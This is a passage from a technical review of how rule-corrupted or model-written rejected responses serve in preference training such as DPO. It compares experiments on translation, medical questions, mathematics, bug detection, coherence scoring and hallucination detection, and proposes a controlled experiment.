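| Method | PV-Miner, main label | PV-Miner, detailed label | SciERC, relations | SciERC, coreference |
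|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| TAB-PO | +4.5 | +6.2 | +7.9 | +10.1 |

Ordinary DPO achieved little, even with realistic errors. TAB-PO adds a loss term that trains the model to imitate any token in the chosen response that it gives a probability below 0.87. Much of the improvement may therefore come from extra imitation of correct answers where the model is unsure. None of the ablations tests this term without rejected responses, so the contribution of the edits remains unknown.

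One result doesn't fit this explanation well. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.25, so that the term covered far fewer tokens, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's main-label score on PV-Miner fell from 80.5 to 61.6. Ordinary DPO, which has no such term, scored 74.8, so weakening the term should have moved the score toward 74.8 rather than far below it.

Fodeh and colleagues argue that ordinary DPO wastes training signal on brackets and field names. Only about 20% of the tokens in PV-Miner outputs and 13% in SciERC outputs affect the scored decisions. But tokens that the model is already nearly certain of, such as most brackets, contribute little to DPO's gradient, so counting them probably overstates how much they divert training from those decisions.

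In the ablations, replacing the rejected outputs based on the confusion table with ones chosen by experts lowered the average score by 0.75 points on PV-Miner and 1.26 on SciERC. The drop is small, but it suggests that a rule informed by the model's own mistakes can at least match expert judgement. There is no run with random wrong labels, so it's unclear whether the confusion table was worth making.

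Creating three rejected responses per correct answer instead of one also helped, raising the average score by 3.12 points on PV-Miner and 0.55 on SciERC.

### Keeping the length the same

Fodeh and colleagues deleted and inserted records, so the rejected response was sometimes shorter than the chosen one and sometimes longer. Hossain and Karmaker addressed length differences by favouring replacements.

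This matters most for short lists. The texts in Hossain and Karmaker's benchmark contain an average of 2.17 pairs of conflicting statements, so leaving out one pair removes almost half of the correct answer. They also contain an average of about 20 statements that appear in only one text, and leaving one out shortens the answer by only about 5%.

However, the synthetic answers were only a fallback for the weak model's answers, so comparing DPO on this mixture with other training methods can't isolate the effect of the replacements. Hossain and Karmaker compared DPO with SFT and with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate extraction. SFT, which used no wrong answers, improved the models most, raising the F1 score of an 8-billion-parameter model by 15 to 28 points, depending on the kind of statement.

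## Comparisons with other sources of rejected responses

A developer choosing how to make rejected responses needs to know whether rules do better or worse than other sources when the chosen responses stay the same. Few experiments test this. Lahlou and colleagues tried steps from weaker models, but they corrupted the digits in those steps too. In the cleanest comparison, which comes from machine translation, rule-based corruption did worse.

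### Damaged translations

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, on about 20,000 pairs. Each source sentence had three translations, by ALMA, GPT-4 and a person. Automatic scorers picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. A second dataset kept the chosen responses but used damaged copies of them as the rejected ones. The rule deleted words with probability 15% and swapped neighbouring words with probability 30%, so "The ferry leaves at noon from the north pier" might become "The leaves ferry at noon the north pier".

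The table shows averages over five languages from two scorers, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET.

| Training | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| SFT on chosen translations | 81.99 | 88.40 | 82.42 | 92.54 |
| Damaged copies rejected | 82.18 | 88.23 | 83.13 | 92.80 |
| Real translations rejected | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

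The loss resembles DPO without a reference model, plus a term for imitating the chosen translation. If the model learned nothing from the rejected responses, it should therefore perform about as well as it would after SFT. Its performance was close to that level when the rejected responses were damaged copies.

Training without a reference model probably put the damaged copies at a disadvantage. Suppose the damage makes a translation $e^{40}$ times less likely, which a few deletions and swaps could easily do. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is already 4 before training starts, so the pair gets a weight of 0.018, compared with 0.5 at the start of DPO. But ordinary DPO didn't help here even with real translations, so it's unclear whether it would have made the damaged ones useful.

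The scorers that selected the real pairs also graded the results, which could favour those pairs. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference. When only one scorer selected the pairs, the other's scores rose about as much, and bilingual raters also preferred the new model's translations from Chinese.

The experiment is good evidence against this particular rule, but a competent translation model rarely drops one word in seven. A rule that mistranslated a single name or date might have done better.

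### Random wrong options

Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, trained models to answer four-option medical exam questions by writing the answer itself, such as the name of a drug. For the rejected response, they picked one of the three wrong options at random, which amounts to a simple entity swap. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO |
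|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 56.0 | 68.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 | 77.5 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.5 | 57.0 | 64.0 |

DPO did worse than SFT on the two models that started out stronger, and better on the weakest. Tanna and Jindal attribute this to prior knowledge. In their account, a random wrong option is rarely close to correct, so rejecting it teaches little to a model that already knows a lot of medicine but still helps one that knows less.

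That may be right, but the evidence is weak. They ran DPO once per model and never tried near misses. DPO's advantage on Llama also disappears on the measure they consider most important, word overlap with the correct answer, where DPO scored 0.113 and SFT 0.124. The test may also have had fewer than the 500 questions the paper reports, because 77.5% of 500 is not a whole number. All the single-run scores are possible with 200 questions, and DPO's lead on Llama would then be 14 questions.

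The paper doesn't report whether DPO started from the SFT model or the untrained one. If it started from the untrained one, the comparison mainly shows that imitating correct answers works well. Exam writers also choose wrong options to tempt students who half know the material, so these rejected responses were probably better than those a rule would produce from a general list of drugs.

### Plausible negative samples

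*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* describes training a model to be wrong convincingly. For each mathematics problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and reinforcement learning makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The rewards work as follows:

- A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer earns 1 point, plus bonuses for a high score from a reward model and for reasoning that a judge model considers sound.
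- A well-formatted solution with the right answer earns only the reasoning bonus.
- A badly formatted solution loses 1 point. Otherwise the model could be "wrong" simply by leaving out the answer.

The reward model gave the resulting solutions scores close to those of correct ones. The Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the scores in one set must move to match those in another, was 1.12 between plausible wrong solutions and correct ones, and 3.70 between ordinary wrong solutions and correct ones. For comparison, one correct solution scored 3.21 and an ordinary wrong one −3.13. But the same reward model had helped train the generator, so the small distance mostly confirms that the training worked and isn't independent evidence that the solutions would fool another evaluator.

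The researchers then used these solutions as rejected responses in DPO on three models already trained with reinforcement learning (RL). The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The paper's averages are lower because the researchers divided the sum of the seven scores by eight.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| RL, then DPO with ordinary sampled errors | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
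| RL, then DPO with errors from a generator trained by a judge model | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| RL, then DPO with plausible errors | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible errors were the only kind that helped all three models, but they added just 0.3 to 0.6 points. The larger Qwen model's gain came entirely from ARC, a set of science questions, and its average on the other six benchmarks fell slightly.

The failure of ordinary sampled errors is more surprising, since most developers use them. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* attributes the failure to errors that are too easy to recognise. It argues that injected errors have the same problem, because breaking the logic of a solution leaves artifacts that reward models detect easily. None of the runs used injected errors, so this remains a prediction.

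One ablation supports using rules. DPO lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 33.3 to 27.0 when the researchers dropped the requirement that the generated answer be wrong, but raised it to 34.5 when they kept it. Correct answers labelled as rejected can evidently do a lot of damage, and a rule that changes numbers rarely produces them.

### How far apart the two answers should be

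Other researchers have asked how much worse the rejected response should be. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 answers per prompt from the model they were about to train and scored them with a reward model. They then built pairs from fixed points in the distribution of scores, where $\mu$ is the mean for that prompt and $s$ the standard deviation. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 when the chosen response was the best of the 200:

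| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B, base | Llama-3-8B, instruct | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 200 | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| $\mu-2s$ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| $\mu-s$ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| $\mu$ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| $\mu+s$ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| $\mu+2s$ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Xiao and colleagues found that rejecting an answer almost as good as the chosen one worked badly for every model. Rejecting the worst answer also worked less well than rejecting a merely poor one, although it gave the lowest training loss of the pairings they tracked. They suspect overfitting. This is another reason not to treat a low loss as success with rule-made pairs, where the loss often falls quickly.

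*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024) reports a similar pattern. In the best of its nine datasets, the rejected translations had about 90% of the original model's quality and the chosen ones about 105%. Results were worse when the rejected translations were very bad or the quality gap between chosen and rejected translations was too wide.

Geng and colleagues found no such penalty for a wide gap. They built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models, always preferring the larger model's answer, and had GPT-4o rate answers from 1 to 5. The trained model improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, and larger gaps made little further difference. Two datasets with small gaps made the model worse. Both paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter model with answers from the models that scored closest to it, so the model was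 trained against answers far better than its own.

Pan and colleagues held the chosen responses fixed and varied the reward gap between them and the rejected responses. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points raised a conversation score only from 31.6 to 33.0, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the score from 28.4 to 29.2. The gap also mattered little for images. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), the average score was 61.0 with the largest-gap pairs, 60.8 with random pairs and 60.0 with the smallest-gap pairs.

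However, another of Pan and colleagues' results fits less well with their view that rejected responses matter little. When they mixed in rejected responses sampled from the model itself, as 10% of the data, the conversation score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and the mathematics score from 80.8 to 82.2. The rise in the conversation score is bigger than any they got by changing only the quality of the rejected responses. The benefit was smaller when the chosen responses were poor, and the score on a truthfulness test fell by about 2 points. Still, for conversation at least, the source of the rejected responses seems to have mattered more than their quality.

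### The model's own errors, or any clear gap?

This evidence can be interpreted in two ways, which lead to opposite recommendations for corruption rules. In the first interpretation, a rejected response is useful when it resembles a mistake the model would make. Rao and colleagues call a model's own failed solutions hard negatives. Pairing them with close corrections raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 17.9 to 22.2. When they replaced the failed solutions with random negatives, the average reached only 19.8.

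*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) gives a reason why near misses could be especially valuable. Training on correct answers made irrelevant text less likely but hardly reduced the probability of plausible wrong answers. The model distinguished these from correct answers once the researchers subtracted the log-probabilities of a second component, trained on wrong answers, from those of the component trained on correct ones. The method isn't DPO, but the result suggests that a model can't learn to reject plausible wrong answers by imitation alone and must also train on wrong answers.

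Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, trained three models to counsel clients who argue against changing a habit. A counsellor can fail by giving in or by arguing back. Before training, the models gave in 3 to 8.5% of the time and argued back 24 to 60% of the time. DPO against giving in had no effect, while DPO against arguing back changed the models, though partly for the worse, because they became less persistent about the client's goal. A rule that injects an error the model hardly ever makes could also have no effect.

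On the second reading, the rejected response only has to be clearly worse. Geng and colleagues argue that the quality difference between two answers gives the model a direction to move in, even if neither answer is as good as its own. Their best dataset, with answers from models of 3 and 1.5 billion parameters, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The standard dataset, built with far stronger models and GPT-4o as judge, raised it to 63.0. They suggest "targeted corruptions to existing data" as a future source of pairs. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that the source of rejected responses can matter little. For models trained to write book reviews in a particular user's style, rejected reviews written by a language model worked about as well as real reviews by other users.

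The second reading supports rule-based corruption less strongly than it seems to. Answers from a large and a small model differ in knowledge, reasoning, clarity and much else, so the model being trained can learn many useful things from each pair. It can learn at most one from a correct answer paired with a copy that has one wrong digit.

It's also hard to place an edited answer on the scales these studies use. In the tests by Taşaltı and colleagues, judge models accepted solutions with one wrong number in the middle about as often as untouched ones. The gap in judge scores would be close to zero, even though one solution is right and the other contains a false statement. Replacing every digit, by contrast, may well produce an answer worse than the worst of 200 samples.

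Only the translation and medical experiments used rejected responses that a program could make, and both used crude rules. The other experiments provide at most indirect evidence about rules. The first reading is probably the better guide for small edits because it fits both the translation result and the algebra of the loss, but nobody has tested it with a good rule.

### The missing experiment

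The experiment that would settle this isn't complicated. Take one model and several thousand mathematics problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. For each problem, keep one of its correct solutions as the chosen response in every run, and change only the rejected response:

| Run | Rejected response |
|---|---|
| Likely edit | A rule changes one result to a wrong number that the model might well write |
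| Unlikely edit | The rule changes the same result to a number that the model would almost never write |
| Model-written | A language model adds one error to the chosen solution on request |
| On-policy | A wrong solution sampled from the model, of about the same length |
| None | SFT on the chosen solutions |

The two rule-made runs would separate how wrong an answer is from how likely the model is to write it. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) explains that existing datasets generally can't separate the two because they don't contain wrong answers of equal quality at chosen distances from the model, so its own experiment used an artificial setting. A corruption rule can come close to this separation with real text because it can put either number in the same place in an answer.

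If one source can't produce a rejected response for a problem, the researchers should drop that problem from every run so that all runs use the same prompts. To match length, they could follow Hossain and Karmaker, who limited how many items a rejected extraction could gain or lose. Each run should also use the same number of pairs and be tuned separately on problems outside the final test.

The sampled solutions will still differ from the chosen ones in many more places than the edited copies do. Picking the closest samples doesn't fully solve this. *DCRM* found that selecting pairs only for closeness removed wanted differences along with the noise. A further run could have the model continue from the middle of the correct solution until it goes wrong, as Lu and colleagues did, so that the two solutions at least share a beginning.

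The test set has to be large. If two trained models disagree on a fifth of the questions, a 2-point difference needs about 2,000 questions to reach two standard errors, and a 1-point difference needs about 8,000. GSM8K's test set has 1,319. Each run would also need repeating a few times, since chance variation in training can easily change the score by a point.

If the unlikely edits worked as well as the model's own errors, developers could use whichever rule is easiest to implement. If only the likely edits did, rules would still be worth using, but developers would first have to find out which mistakes the model makes.

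## Tests on real errors after training on artificial ones

If a model trained on rule-corrupted text mainly learns to recognise edits, it should handle new edits well and natural errors badly. Transfer tests check this directly, and researchers have run them for years, but mostly on detectors, which judge whether a text contains an error, or correctors, which also try to fix it. None of the studies below used DPO.

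Their results still matter for preference training because DPO trains a kind of detector. Its loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, is the standard loss for a classifier that picks the better of two answers, with the margin $m$ as its score. A cue that misleads a detector can therefore mislead DPO. A developer could run a transfer test on a DPO model by pairing correct answers with natural wrong ones and counting how often the correct answer gets the higher implicit reward.

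Detecting errors and avoiding them are different skills. A detector has to notice an error in existing text, while a model trained with DPO only has to become less likely to write one. Passing or failing a detection test therefore doesn't show whether training has reduced the model's own mistakes.

### Three causes of failure

Suppose a restaurant chain wants a program that finds wrong prices on its menus. To train it, a developer takes correct menus and, in half of them, uses a rule to replace one price with a random number. The program does very well on new menus altered by the same rule but fails on menus with real pricing errors.

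One possible cause is a corruption artifact. If the rule writes £7.5 where the menus have £7.50, the program can learn to detect the missing zero without learning anything about prices.

The artificial errors may also be a different mix from the real ones. The rule might price a soup at £61, whereas most real mistakes on menus are last year's prices. A program can correctly learn that absurd prices are wrong, but that won't help it catch a soup listed at £6.50 that should cost £7.

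The third is a different base rate, the share of texts that contain an error. Suppose the program catches 90% of wrong menus and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If half the menus are wrong, most of its warnings are correct. With the same rates, if only 100 in 20,000 menus are wrong, the program catches 90 of them but also flags 995 correct menus, so 92% of its warnings are false.

Base rates of errors hardly matter for DPO, because it compares two answers to the same prompt and doesn't classify single answers as containing an error or not. So when a detector fails on real data, low precision (few of its warnings are correct) is less worrying for preference training than low recall (it misses many errors).

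### Inserted errors in multiplication and Sudoku

In their self-correction experiment, Wu and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles step by step. They trained one copy of each model only on correct solutions and another on a mixture in which a fifth of the solutions contained one to four wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They excluded the wrong steps from the loss, so the model was trained to notice and correct errors but not to make them.

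For multiplication, they used six rules to insert errors. They chose how often to use each rule by checking which mixture gave a separate Gemma model the best final accuracy.

| Rule | Share of errors in addition steps (%) | Share in other steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Get a carry wrong | 50 | 0 |
| Replace two neighbouring digits | 20 | 40 |
| Replace one digit with any other | 12.5 | 25 |
| Replace one digit with one at most 2 away | 12.5 | 25 |
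| Add a random whole number from −10 to 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Add a random whole number from −100 to 100 | 2.5 | 5 |

To check how well the artificial errors matched real ones, they collected 100 faulty solutions from each model trained on clean data and ran the rules 10,000 times at the step where each solution first went wrong. The rules reproduced the exact error at least once for 95 to 99% of the solutions, depending on the model. For about 70% of Qwen's errors, the rules had more than a 15% chance of producing that exact error.

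For the transfer test, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off right after the first error and had the model continue. They counted an error as noticed if the model's next step included a statement that there was a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The natural errors came from the copy of the model trained on clean solutions.

| Model and task | Measure | Inserted errors (%) | Natural errors (%) |
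|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Noticed | 94 | 8 |
| Gemma, multiplication | Noticed | 83 | 20 |
| Qwen, multiplication | Noticed | 100 | 78 |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected | 99 | 40 |

The share of errors noticed fell steeply in every case except Qwen on multiplication, and even there the share corrected fell by more than half.

Base rates can't explain these results, because every solution in the test contained an error. For multiplication, an artifact in the wrong step is also an unlikely explanation, because the inserted errors included nearly all the natural ones, digit for digit.

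A more likely explanation is that the errors occurred in different places. The coverage check applied the rules to steps the model had already got wrong, but training applied them to random steps, most of which the model could probably do. A model that can work out that 1234 × 8 is 9872 can tell that an inserted 9972 is wrong. But if the model wrote 9972 itself, it will probably get 9972 again when it redoes the step. This fits Qwen's results on multiplication, where it repeated the original error in a quarter of the cases it failed to correct. However, Wu and colleagues also tried more complex ways of choosing where to insert errors, and these didn't help.

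If this explanation is right, the problem is smaller for DPO, because the chosen response contains the correct result at the edited step and the model doesn't have to detect the error on its own. The rule should still edit steps that the model is likely to get wrong, since the model would rarely make an error at an easy step. A developer could find the harder steps by first sampling a few solutions from the model.

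The largest fall, from 94% to 8%, is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues checked coverage only for multiplication. Half of their artificial Sudoku errors were invalid moves, such as a number that clashes with another in its row. The other half filled a cell that still had more than one possible number. Natural errors may have contained these two types in quite different proportions.

Training on inserted errors improved some final scores. Sudoku accuracy rose by roughly 10% for Qwen and Llama but did not rise for Gemma, and the gains on multiplication were below 5%. Qwen detected so few natural Sudoku errors that correcting them is unlikely to explain its whole gain. Training may have reduced the number of errors it made, which is what a developer wants from DPO, but the experiment didn't measure this separately.

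#### Recovering from a flawed first step

Wu and colleagues briefly tried having language models insert the errors, but the models often announced that they were making a mistake, or made implausible ones. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, December 2025) also used model-written errors and reported a more encouraging result. In that study, GPT-4o-mini wrote the first step of a solution with one subtle error in it. One such step gave each interior angle of a regular polygon with $n$ sides as $180n/(n-2)$ degrees instead of $180(n-2)/n$.

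Qwen3-4B then continued from the flawed step. Reinforcement learning rewarded it only for a correct final answer, so it had to learn to recover without a fixed correction to imitate. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100.

| Training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a flawed first step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning without flawed steps | 41 | 19 |
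| With calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| With reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| With both | 41 | 24 |

The model trained on both kinds of flawed step solved five more of the flawed problems than the model trained without them. If one model succeeded where the other failed on a fifth of the problems, the standard error of that difference would be about 4.5 problems, so chance could easily explain it. Amjith and colleagues warn that the error bars overlap.

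GPT-4o-mini also wrote the flawed steps in the test, so the last column doesn't measure transfer to natural errors. The ordinary problems come closer, because any mistake there is the model's own. The model solved 41 of the 100 ordinary problems after either training method. If it had learned to recover from its own mistakes, its score should have risen, although 100 problems are too few to rule out a small gain.

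### Injected bugs and real repositories

Bug detection provides the clearest separation between a different mix of errors and a different base rate. This Python function contains a typical bug, a wrong variable:

```python
def area(width, height):
    return width * width
```

Real bugs of this kind are scarce, so researchers usually train detectors on injected ones. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) reports that such detectors often exceed 90% accuracy on injected bugs, but that their precision on real software repositories was below 10%, and in one case 2%.

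To find out why, He and colleagues trained a detector on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with an injected wrong variable. The detector was nearly perfect on a test set of 336 correct functions and 336 with injected bugs. Replacing the injected bugs with 336 real ones from GitHub reduced precision by 7% and recall by 56%. Adding tens of thousands more correct functions, to match how rare bugs are in practice, reduced precision to 3% but couldn't change recall, because the bugs were the same.

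Moving from injected to real bugs therefore mainly lowered recall, while the lower share of buggy functions reduced only precision. In a later experiment, a detector trained only on injected bugs caught 35% of the real wrong variables with a precision of 3.4%. A rough calculation implies that it flagged about 5.4% of the correct functions. At that false alarm rate, its precision would have been only 9% even if it had caught every bug. With equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, the same detector would have had a precision of 87%.

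The loss of recall is the finding relevant to preference training. He and colleagues picked the injected bugs at random from all possible ones, so many of the wrong variables were probably easier to spot than the ones programmers actually confuse. The experiment can't show how much of the loss comes from such differences and how much from artifacts.

#### A second phase on real bugs

He and colleagues largely fixed the precision problem by training in two phases. The detector first learned from about 150,000 injected bugs and as many correct functions, then from a few hundred real bugs among tens of thousands of correct functions. They also tested each component separately on wrong variables, wrong operators and swapped function arguments. Each table cell gives precision, then recall, in percent.

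| Training | Wrong variable | Wrong operator | Swapped arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs, half of all functions | 3 / 35 | 10 / 49 | 1 / 40 |
| Real bugs, at a realistic rate | 0 / 0 | 48 / 26 | 0 / 0 |
| Both datasets mixed together | 6 / 24 | 13 / 42 | 2 / 33 |
| Injected bugs, then injected bugs at a realistic rate | 36 / 6 | 27 / 6 | 44 / 8 |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs at a realistic rate | 65 / 14 | 52 / 44 | 74 / 6 |

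A realistic bug rate alone made the detectors flag code much less often, which raised precision but lost most of the recall. Using real bugs in the second phase then improved both measures for wrong variables and wrong operators. For wrong operators, recall rose from 6% to 44%, nearly its level after the first phase.

For swapped arguments, the second phase seems to have mainly made the detector more cautious. Across all warning thresholds, the two-phase detector had no clear advantage over one trained only on injected bugs. Its 74% precision was also measured on only 19 warnings. He and colleagues then ran the detectors on new repositories and checked 100 of the swapped-argument warnings by hand. Only 17 were bugs, and 3 were lesser problems with the code. Warnings about wrong variables were more accurate, with 50 bugs and 10 lesser problems per 100 warnings.

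Training on the injected bugs first still helped. Without this step, the detectors for wrong variables and swapped arguments learned to label every function as correct. Mixing the injected and real bugs worked badly because the injected ones outnumbered the real ones, by 147,409 to 626 for wrong variables.

Developers could easily try the same order with DPO by training first on rule-made pairs and then on a small set of the model's own errors. Instead mixing a few hundred natural errors into a large pool of rule-made ones might have little benefit.

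Better bug injection can also help, but not by itself. BugLab, an earlier system, learns which bugs to inject while it trains the detector. He et al. tried BugLab with another type of neural network. For wrong-operator bugs, replacing random bugs with BugLab's in the first phase raised recall after the second phase from 12% to 32%. Without the second phase, precision stayed at 3%.

### Shuffled text and real incoherence

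The shuffle test is the most common test for programs that score coherence. A program receives a text and a copy with its sentences in random order, and has to pick the original. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained the language model RoBERTa on this task for ten minutes. It reached 97.8% accuracy on newspaper articles, compared with the previous record of about 93%.

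Laban and colleagues argue that the model most likely learned features specific to shuffled text and would make a poor judge of coherence. They inferred this without testing the trained model on any other kind of incoherence. A model can also score high without learning such features. GPT-2-medium, an early text generator that they did not train on shuffled text, scored 91.2% on the same articles by picking whichever version it gave the higher probability.

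They also made the test harder by shuffling blocks of several sentences. Shuffling a 20-sentence text one sentence at a time can break up to 19 transitions, but shuffling blocks of five can break at most three. With blocks of five, GPT-2-medium's average accuracy over news, legal texts and Reddit posts fell from 94.5% to 77.9%. On Reddit posts alone, it was 53.8%, close to guessing. People's accuracy on news articles stayed around 95% whatever the block size. They didn't run the RoBERTa model on this version of the test, so these results don't show whether it relied on shortcuts.

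#### Machine translations and summaries

*Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that coherence scorers fail on real text. The researchers trained five existing scorers on shuffled newspaper articles, then had them compare machine translations of news articles with human translations, which people had judged more coherent. The last column shows the results of training the scorers on translations instead. All figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly, and guessing would give 50.

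| Scorer | Shuffled articles | Translations, trained on shuffled articles | Translations, trained on translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.6 | 51.8 | 48.7 |
| Neural entity grid | 84.4 | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| Lexicalized entity grid | 88.5 | 49.3 | 56.8 |
| Transferable model | 91.8 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Unified model | 93.2 | 43.4 | 77.4 |

The scorer that did best on shuffled articles did worst on translations, where it fell below chance and so tended to give the machine's version the higher score. The two best scorers on shuffled articles matched people's rankings least closely on summaries made from extracted sentences.

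A different mix of errors is enough to explain the result for translations. As Mohiuddin and colleagues point out, translation systems mostly work sentence by sentence, so the human and machine versions have their sentences in the same order. Even a scorer that judged sentence order perfectly could not use it to tell the two versions apart.

Training on translations helped the unified model greatly, but not necessarily by teaching it about coherence. In every training pair, a person wrote the better text and a machine wrote the worse one, so the model could have learned to recognise machine translation instead. A fairer measure is how well the model's rankings of different machine translations agreed with people's rankings, and this agreement rose only from 0.78 to 0.83.

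Training on real examples doesn't always solve the problem either. Mohiuddin and colleagues also used real conversations to train the scorers to pick the next message from 100 candidates. The best scorer put the correct message first in only 18% of cases in one dataset and 7% in the other. The scorers seem to have been weak, which may explain some of their failures after training on shuffled text.

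#### Better transfer from the same rule

Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, kept the shuffled newspaper articles as training data but started from XLNet, a large pretrained language model. They tested the trained model on shuffled articles, pairs of machine-written summaries rated by experts, texts in which one sentence came from elsewhere, and short stories with a right and a wrong ending. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

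| Model, trained on shuffled articles | Shuffled articles | Summaries | Foreign sentence, news | Foreign sentence, Wikipedia | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified model | 94.1 | 46.3 | 67.2 | 56.0 | 49.4 |
| XLNet, scoring layer only | 71.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 51.7 |
| XLNet, all layers | 98.2 | 64.8 | 92.0 | 70.9 | 71.8 |
| XLNet, more and harder shuffles | 98.6 | 67.2 | 93.4 | 72.0 | 74.6 |

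The story-ending result is the best evidence that a model can learn something general from a crude rule. Training on shuffled news raised accuracy to 72%, even though the wrong endings don't involve shuffling. XLNet's pretraining alone doesn't explain this, because training only the layer that turns its output into a score gave 52%. But there was no comparison with a model whose whole network was trained on an unrelated task, so some of the improvement may come from training the whole network, whatever the task.

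Most of the gain over the unified model came from the stronger language model. For the last row, Jwalapuram and colleagues compared each article with five shuffled copies instead of one, choosing the copies that the model scored as most coherent. They also added a second objective to keep training stable. Together, these changes improved the results on real text and story endings by less than 3 points. Today's models are far stronger than XLNet, so they may learn more from simple corruptions than the early scorers did, but this is a guess.

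The rule that transfers best depends on which errors matter. Jwalapuram and colleagues trained two models on the same news source, one on shuffled articles and the other on articles containing a foreign sentence. The model trained on shuffled articles ranked 66.6% of the summary pairs correctly, compared with 57.9% for the other. On stories continued by different language models, the model trained on foreign sentences agreed slightly better with people, at 0.50 against 0.48. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that sentence order matters more in summaries because summaries of one article have similar content, while different continuations of a story vary more in content.

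#### Rules against model-written sentences

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CoUDA*, compared rule-made and model-written incoherence as training data for a scorer that rates machine-written summaries. They damaged coherent news and Wikipedia passages by shuffling the sentences, replacing one with a similar sentence from another text, or replacing one with a sentence written by a language model. The table gives the correlation between the scorer's ranking and people's, where 100 is perfect agreement.

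| Incoherent training texts | Summaries of the same article | All summaries together |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 56.3 | 58.2 |
| Sentence from another text | 53.8 | 59.4 |
| Model-written sentence | 57.6 | 62.9 |
| Shuffled, and sentence from another text | 56.6 | 61.5 |
| Shuffled, and model-written sentence | 60.0 | 65.6 |

Model-written sentences worked better than sentences from another text, but only by about 4 points, and they required much more care. When the language model could read the whole passage, it often wrote a sentence that fitted perfectly, and Zhu and colleagues would then have labelled a coherent text as incoherent. A scorer trained on such data had a correlation of only 30.2 for summaries of the same article. Hiding the text on one side of the gap raised this to 53.7. Shuffling avoids most of this problem, and a scorer trained on shuffled text alone agreed with people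 almost as well as one trained on the carefully controlled model-written sentences.

### Model-written errors

Work on hallucinations (statements that a source or context doesn't support) mostly uses errors that a language model writes on request. These errors are artificial but not produced by rules, and they can carry the style of the model that wrote them.

In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) had six language models write hallucinated replies in three sets of conversations. Detectors had an average F1 of 0.938 when tested on errors from the same model they were trained on, and 0.846 on errors from the other models. Training on errors from several models at once gave 0.878. Xie and colleagues say detectors can exploit differences in style as a shortcut. They didn't test the detectors on natural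 hallucinations, where the drop might be larger.

They also removed one type of error at a time from the training data. Detectors caught nonsensical replies almost as well without training on any. For replies that confused one entity with another, F1 fell from 0.858 to 0.451 in one set of conversations and by less in the others. Detectors seem to need training examples of each kind of subtle error, which would be a reason to use several corruption rules instead of one.

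In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) did test on natural errors. They had a language model insert false claims, such as a wrong number or an invented comparison, into reviews of scientific papers by rewriting single sentences in the reviewer's style. A detector trained on these reviews lost 0.01 to 0.02 in F1 on average when tested on errors inserted by a different model. This loss is much smaller than the one Xie and colleagues found, possibly because rewriting one sentence leaves less room for a model's style than writing a whole reply.

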